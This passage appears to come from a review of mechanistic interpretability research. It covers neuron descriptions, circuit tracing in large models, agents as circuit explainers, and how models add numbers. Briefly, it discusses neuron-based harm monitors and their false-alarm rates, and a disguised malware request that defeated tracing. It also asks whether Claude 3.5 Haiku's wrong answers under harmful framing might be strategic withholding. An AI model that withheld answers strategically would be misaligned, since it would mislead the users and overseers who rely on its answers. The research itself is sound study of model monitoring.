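They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every run of the model, which raised its loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that increase would reduce the probability of the correct next token to about 94% of its former value. Most of what these neurons contribute therefore comes from their strongest activations, which are also the easiest to interpret.

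Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

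AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Three tests checked whether the descriptions were any good.

- Detection. A judge model read a description and had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- Simulation. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, for passages where the neuron was highly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
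- Synthesis. Using the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results are far better than those of 2023, but the 95% figure comes from an easy comparison with random text, which rarely contains anything close to what the neuron detects. A monitor would also face many more ordinary passages than relevant ones. If a neuron were strongly active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge were wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identified.

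It is also unclear how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from the models. Between the two sets of tests, researchers changed the model's size and architecture, the tools, the explainers and the definition of success. To separate the effect of the models from that of the other changes, someone would have to run the 2026 methods on GPT-2.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the model's output, while most work on neurons is about what activates them. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is independent of Goodfire.

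One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model's output toward "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but its effect is the same in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which addresses an old concern that each layer might represent concepts differently. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

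These findings help more with reading what a model is about to say than with recognising what a prompt is about. If an engineer found the "John" neuron on a list of neurons active during password cracking and used it as an alarm, prompts about the Bible would also set it off. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do, although they can help in audits.

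### Small groups of neurons

Even if each neuron is readable, a behaviour might depend on too many of them for anyone to follow. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026; work first released by the research organisation Transluce in November 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The model has about 459,000 neurons at every position, but a circuit of about 200, counting a neuron once for each position where it acts, almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the preference.

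Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features, largely because they measured the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons themselves. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Switching to neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate estimate of each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

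Arora and colleagues chose their task in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire and Imperial College London, searched for groups of neurons without specifying any behaviour. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they recorded the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and looked for neurons that were repeatedly influential together.

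One group of six neurons makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". When Shilov and colleagues ablated these neurons, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". They then kept the six neurons and four that are almost always active, and ablated the other 86,006 neurons in the same six layers. The model's predictions after "an" barely changed.

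The six neurons partly duplicate one another, much like backup heads, so ablating any one of them has almost no effect. Other groups, including one that copies names from earlier in the text, depend on a single member.

This search left most of the model's behaviour unexplained. On new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for random groups. They accounted for twelve or more layers at once in 3.3% of cases. Common phrases were the largest category, at 42.3% of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified. The search could have missed many groups, since it considered only the last position in each prompt and put each neuron in one group at a time. Still, the results don't support the idea that a handful of neurons explains the typical prediction.

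### A smaller share of a much larger number

The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

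In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, the share of neurons needed per token fell as model size increased. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons (roughly 1.33 million, compared with 37,000), so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Increase in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
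|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A human reader's workload depends on the number of neurons, not their share of the total. At one minute per neuron, reading every neuron needed for one token would take about six weeks of full-time work for the smallest Gemma model and more than two years for the largest.

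Automated analysis makes this work more manageable, because an agent has to describe each neuron only once. The largest Gemma model has about 2.7 million poles, a large but finite job, and the number of poles grows more slowly than the number of weights. Working out how 286,000 contributions combine to produce one token is harder. A constant percentage of obscure neurons also becomes a larger problem as the count rises. If 3% of the needed neurons were impossible to understand, that would be about 420 per token in the smallest model and 8,600 in the largest, and anyone trying to rule out a hidden behaviour would have to worry about all of them.

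Explaining a narrower behavior takes far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues' circuit had about 200 because it explained only the choice between two verb forms and left every other neuron at its average value. The much larger counts from inneratom-ai are what it takes to preserve the model's predictions in general, with the remaining neurons set to zero, so they are a problem mainly for complete reverse-engineering. The fixed 2.9% limit on the increase in loss may also exaggerate the trend slightly, because larger models start with a lower loss and are therefore allowed a smaller absolute increase.

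Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. In the replication, inneratom-ai counted this expert and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

Expert neurons may also look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

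The post's title goes beyond what its data support. The replication measured how many neurons a model uses and did not test whether people can understand them. Cammarata claims that each neuron has a coherent job, which could be true even if a model needed 286,000 neurons per token. The replication does rule out the inference that large models become simpler to follow because they use a smaller fraction of their neurons.

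### Which texts the neurons see

Another objection is that success on ordinary text proves little, because interpretability should help people anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). The post suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

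A neuron's description summarises only the examples that someone happened to collect. If a neuron for voyages also responded to a particular kind of jailbreak, and the corpus contained no jailbreaks, its description would look accurate but omit the most important case. The synthesis test would not catch this error, because it checks only whether the described text activates the neuron, not whether other text leaves it inactive. Smith and colleagues' SAEs at DeepMind had a similar weakness, which became obvious only on unfamiliar prompts.

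Neither post has a reply from Goodfire, although inneratom-ai asked for one. Goodfire concedes part of both objections in its own publications. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure changes with the thresholds, and Shilov and colleagues found that the groups they discovered depended on the data they searched. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim by labelling neurons. If that study included jailbreaks and nonsense as well as ordinary text, it would also address the choice of dataset.

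## Tracing circuits directly inside large models

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to find a circuit, not just describe what a neuron or feature responds to. Most of the circuits described so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also traced circuits in models much closer to the frontier of their time. DeepMind's researchers used the tools of the small-model studies, and Anthropic's built new ones.

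### Multiple-choice questions in a model with 70 billion weights

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 80 layers of 64 heads each. They chose a task that smaller versions of the model could not do. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version gave the letter of the right answer 26% of the time, which is about chance, and scored 32% when judged on the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. The smaller model evidently had some of the knowledge but could not use it to pick the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues investigated only how the model gets from knowledge to letter, using six topics on which the large model scored well.

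Patching all 5,200 heads and MLPs one at a time would have been slow, so they first narrowed the search with a cheaper method, direct logit attribution. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a single run of the model is enough to calculate each component's direct contribution to the scores of the four letters:

contribution = U · c / r

Here c is what the component adds at the last token, U is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for A, B, C and D, and r is the size of the final vector. Subtracting the average over the four letters leaves only the component's preference for one letter over the others.

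Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, which recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question. But when they patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller total effect, possibly because later layers reduce scores that are too strong.

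The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads. If the right answer is C, they work roughly as follows.

1. At the last token, other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of answer C and copy information about it.
2. The correct letter head uses this information to look for something like "the third item in the list".
3. It finds a match at the label "C", attends there and copies the letter, which raises the score of "C".

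The first step is necessary because a label comes before its answer and information in the model flows only forwards, so the position of the label "C" contains no information about the text of answer C. Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for this part of the circuit, and did not investigate how the model determines which answer is right.

The researchers tested whether the correct letter heads track an item's position in the list, such as "third", by compressing the heads' queries and keys. Three dimensions were enough for the heads to work as well as before on ordinary questions. If those dimensions represent only position, the compressed heads should also work with other labels. They still worked when the punctuation changed or the prompt's opening sentence was removed. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, they recovered only a third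 to half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself performed badly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

When the labels were random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which weakens the preference for the right label. The heads therefore seem to combine a general feature for place in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads in six lines of pseudocode, but warned that the summary might not predict how they behave with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

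The search for the responsible heads thus also worked in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but the explanation of what those heads represent was only partly right. Model size may not be the cause, since circuits in GPT-2 Small also fail on reworded sentences.

### How to draw an attribution graph

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) details Anthropic's method, which breaks the MLPs down into learned features and traces how these affect one another on a single prompt.

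1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the model's MLPs together instead of one layer at a time. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a "replacement model".
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record where its heads attend and where the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. They fix the attention at the recorded values and add the missing amounts back as "error nodes". On this prompt, the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original.
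3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is a(s) · w(s, t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s, t) is the weight of all the direct routes between them. Because attention is fixed, the edges leading into t add up to its total input.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.
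5. They read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. They test the resulting story by steering the original model. If the graph shows that one group of features drives another, then suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the output accordingly.

The last step is essential because the correction in step 2 makes the outputs match by construction, whether or not the graph shows the model's real steps. Without the correction, the replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. Larger models also seem harder to imitate. The error in reconstructing MLP outputs was about 11.5% for the small model with 10 million features, but 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku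 even with 30 million.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

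The graph contained both an indirect path and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. On the indirect path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features that promote the word "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. The features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. In a more demanding test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model could have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it name the capital of the inserted state.

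Some steering results are less informative because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer. In a broader test by Ameisen and colleagues, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. Predictions were reasonably accurate for effects a few layers later but much less accurate for effects in layers beyond that.

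### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts themselves, so the success rate could be higher or lower on the prompts that matter in an investigation.

The most serious gap is that the graphs show what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it, because the method holds attention fixed. When an induction head predicts "Sally" after a second "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the two "Aunt"s matched. On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the letter came from the right option, but not how the model selected that option. In this respect the newer method explains less than Lieberum and colleagues'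 older one.

Error nodes are another problem, because nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal. The transcoder is especially likely to imitate the model badly on strange prompts like this one, which are also the prompts an investigator is especially likely to care about.

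The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. The features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. As with sparse autoencoders, larger dictionaries had even narrower features. This is one reason the researchers have to group features into supernodes by hand.

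### Why harmful framing makes a model choose the wrong answer

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) returned to multiple-choice questions and examined attention directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

They first checked whether the framing had changed which answer the model represented as true. A feature for "correct answer" was less active than before, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. They then looked at the heads that select the answer, which have much the same function as Chinchilla's correct letter heads. With the framing, the answer-selecting heads often attended to the wrong option, so the mistake was already present before later layers could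 have reversed a correct choice.

To find the cause, the researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If each x in the score x(i)ᵀ · M · x(j) is approximately a sum of feature directions d, scaled by their activations f, the score becomes

s(i, j) ≈ Σ f(a, i) · f(b, j) · (d(a)ᵀ · M · d(b)), summing over all pairs of features a and b

The last factor shows whether a head attends more or less strongly when feature a is active at the attending position and feature b is active at the position it might attend to. This is laborious because there are so many pairs. With 200 active features at each position, there would be 40,000 for every head and every two positions.

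Normally, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer pairs with the "correct answer" feature and draws attention to the right option. Under harmful framing, a "refuse-and-redirect" feature also pairs with features for harmful content. In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. Here, the pairing lowers attention to the right option, often by enough that the model chooses the wrong one. In a typical answer-selecting head, the value for this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs.

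Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy to 93%, but weakening a refusal feature might make the model more forthcoming for many reasons. The researchers got the same result when they changed only how the feature affected attention in some middle-layer heads, which is much better evidence for the proposed mechanism. Making the model represent the wrong option as more harmful also raised accuracy, to 81%.

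But making the right option look less harmful did not reliably restore the correct answer. The researchers suggest the model may assess harm across many features and layers. The refuse-and-redirect feature also interacted, in ways they could not explain, with parts of the activations that their features did not capture. They ask readers to treat these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

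The mechanism bears on whether the model was strategically misleading the user. With two options, a model that always chose the wrong answer would score 0%. A score near 50% looks more like interference with how the model usually chooses, but it could also mean the model consistently withheld the answer on about half the questions. Before chat training, the model scored 100% even with the harmful framing. It is unclear whether later training created the mechanism or made an existing one apply to these questions.

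### Labour, coverage and reliability

The Chinchilla study did not require training a second network, but its results apply to only one step of one task, and experts had to work out the role of each group of heads. Attribution graphs take a lot of work up front because someone must first train the transcoder. Researchers can then draw a graph for any prompt, but fully annotating one can take one to two hours. The study of harmful framing started with the features and a good idea of which heads to examine, so it is little guide to how long a similar investigation would take from scratch.

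Attribution graphs cover the widest range of behaviour, from the prompt to the answer, but each applies to a single prompt. The other two studies cover less of the computation but test it on many more questions. The finding about the refuse-and-redirect feature, though preliminary, is therefore probably more reliable than any single graph as a claim about a type of prompt. Of the three, only the Chinchilla study systematically changed the question format to see where its explanation would fail.

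Engineers cannot yet use any of these methods to reliably explain an arbitrary answer from a large model, partly because the methods require so much expert work. Several groups tried to reduce that work in 2026.

### Handing the work to AI

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free tools for open models, which let outside researchers build on attribution graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used the tools on Gemma-2-2B and had a language model label and group the features. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. The system found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Its groups scored about as well as human ones or better on automated tests of interpretability, but its labels were too coarse to capture how the model does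 arithmetic.

Fast annotation lets researchers search for surprising behaviour instead of starting from a chosen example. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which would have taken a person at least 1,000 hours at the usual rate. A second language model chose ten for human review, and two of these were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active as the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model then named the Flathead River.

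*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process in Llama 3.1 8B, including the tracing. It used the model's own neurons, so it did not require training a transcoder. The method measured which words in the prompt activated each neuron and which possible answers the neuron promoted, then grouped neurons with similar profiles. A language model described the groups, and another tried to predict the profiles from the descriptions. Predictions of the effects of prompt words had an average correlation of 0.774 with the real values when based on the language model's descriptions, and 0.779 when based on an expert's. For the effects on answers, the language model's descriptions did better than the expert's, at 0.812 against 0.648. The comparison favours the language model because it could submit the best of 20 attempts.

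On the Dallas question, ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups by hand. Their tracing method also omits neurons' effects on where attention heads attend, so automation has not removed the largest gap in attribution graphs.

Other groups gave agents a known circuit and asked them to explain its parts by running experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 analysed six published circuits in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. It made about 14 tool calls per component and often reached the same conclusions as the human experts. But the same model also often matched the experts when it could only read a fixed set of experimental results.

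Agreement with experts was a poor test. Claude had memorised the circuit for names in GPT-2 Small and could list its heads without running an experiment. But its answers got worse when Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it was not relying on memory alone. The human explanations were also sometimes wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but it attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of a broader set of examples.

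Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorisation by testing agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their system makes an agent observe each component, propose a role for it and test the proposal by intervening on the model. The best agents chose the correct category, out of five, for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks.

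Results on a naturally trained model varied much more. For a circuit of ten components in Llama-3-8B, human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini often treated a signal that only correlated with the right answer as a cause of it. Across the main benchmark, the stronger agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

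Better coding will not help if an agent does not test its explanation by intervening on the model. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It described the tasks correctly as often as their own system did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

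## Addition in one-layer models and in large language models

Addition is a rare case in which researchers can compare a large model with a complete account of the same ability in a small one. One of the most thorough explanations of any learned algorithm is of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers, and several groups have since investigated whether large language models add in the same way.

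The small model performs modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number p, much as a clock does at 12. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 gives 1, the remainder after dividing 8 by 7.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers, a and b, modulo p = 113. They used its weights and activations to work out how it does this.

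1. It turns each number into an angle, representing a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number called the frequency. This spaces the numbers evenly around a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
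4. The model does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The angles for 3 and 5 are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, which add up to one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The correct answer, 1, therefore scores 1.00. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, are 51.4 degrees away and score 0.62, which is not far below the correct answer's score. A second frequency, k = 2, doubles every angle, so 0 and 2 are 102.9 degrees away and score −0.22.

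| Candidate answers to 3 + 5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, the closest wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a little noise could change the result. The trained model relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, the correct answer would score 5.00 and the best wrong answer about 2.59.

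If this account is correct, the matrix that converts neuron activations into scores should contain only the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten directions described the matrix with an error of under 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each responded mainly to one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with values from a formula raised the loss by 3% but did not affect accuracy.

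Ablation also supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly hurt performance, whereas removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The parts of the output that the explanation left out were apparently noise.

### Sudden generalization during training

Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all the training sums correctly but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

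Because the team knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the model did on its training sums without the five frequencies, and how well it did on all sums with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorized answers and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Weight decay, a pressure during training towards smaller weights, then removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

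Testing only the model's answers would have missed thousands of passes of steady progress. But the measurements required knowing which frequencies the finished model would use, so they could be used to explain the jump only afterwards. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

### A second algorithm for the same task

A slightly different network can learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer networks on modular addition with p = 59. The network with ordinary attention learned the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. The other had constant attention, so its attention shares could not depend on the numbers. This second network also placed the numbers on circles, but it used an algorithm they called the Pizza.

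This algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. The direction of that midpoint from the centre determines the answer, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 7 and k = 1, the correct answer to 3 + 5 now scores 0.62 instead of 1.00. The answer to 2 + 6 is the same, but it scores only 0.22 because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

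The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network compensated for the algorithm's weakness by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues found that the network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. Other networks learned more complicated procedures. Researchers could not have identified a network's algorithm from the circles alone, and the same problem arises in large models.

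### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

It was not obvious that language models would use circles for ordinary addition, which, unlike modular addition, never wraps around to zero. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work on modular addition to related mathematical operations and described Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, as specific to modular addition.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, nevertheless found waves in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. They first trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new questions right. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the answer, and others raised those of every second, fifth or tenth number.

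A Fourier feature represents a number n by cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which repeat every T numbers. A period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a period of 10 identifies the last digit. Long periods give only a rough idea of a number's size. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model used both short-period and long-period features by filtering them out of different parts of the model and measuring its accuracy.

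| Where the filter applied | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this explanation. Without long periods in the MLPs, the answers were wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short periods in the attention layers, they were wrong by less than 6.

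When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and developed no Fourier features. GPT-2 Small trained the same way reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model. So a network trained only on ordinary addition would have been a worse guide to language models than one trained on modular addition, even though ordinary addition looks more like the task language models perform.

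The group also tested models without further training. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, 93% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of GPT-4's wrong answers. The researchers could not examine GPT-4's activations. Its errors are only weak evidence of Fourier features, since a person who forgets to carry a 1 also makes mistakes of exactly 10.

### A helix or a bag of heuristics

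Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm itself in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models correctly added two numbers from 0 to 99 in 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of cases, respectively. In all three models, Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe each number's representation as a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, using nine quantities per number.

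To test the description, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's real activations. A general statistical summary that, like the helix, used nine quantities raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary on some other tasks, including division and multiplication, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

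Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J adds in three stages: attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and the later layers convert it into an answer. They had good evidence that a helix for a + b appears in the middle of the model, but they could not isolate the multiplications that would produce it. They noted that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated them in the one-layer model either. The evidence therefore fits the Clock but does not rule out something like the Pizza. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

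*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. It reached a different conclusion, and argues that these models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm. One neuron in Llama-3-8B, for example, is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number.

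They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama-3-8B as following at least one such rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. The ablations are better evidence than the classification, which was fairly generous because the researchers chose the categories themselves and counted a neuron if 60% of its strongest activations fitted a rule.

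The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. Similarly, a rule for results between 150 and 180 gives the same kind of rough estimate as a wave with a long period. The accounts disagree about whether the neurons jointly build one representation of the sum or each separately promote certain answers. The helix for a + b favours the first view. But Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, which is hard to reconcile with one general procedure for arithmetic.

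Both lines of research suggest that many errors come from weak or noisy signals. In Llama-3-8B, at least as many rules applied to the sums the model got wrong as to the sums it got right, but they raised the right answer's score slightly less when the model got the sum wrong. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites earlier work in which how accurately a model did arithmetic depended on how closely its representation of the answer followed a clean wave.

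### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 using attribution graphs, which do not assume that the model represents numbers as waves. They found two parallel paths. One combined "near 36" with "near 60" to give a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. The model combined these two results to get 95.

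Zhou and colleagues had found much the same division between rough size and exact last digit in GPT-2 XL. The individual steps look more like the heuristics, because the last digit comes from what the researchers call a lookup table, with a feature for each combination of digits. The tool may exaggerate this resemblance, because a sparse dictionary has to describe a circle as separate features for different parts of it, which could make a smooth rotation look like a table.

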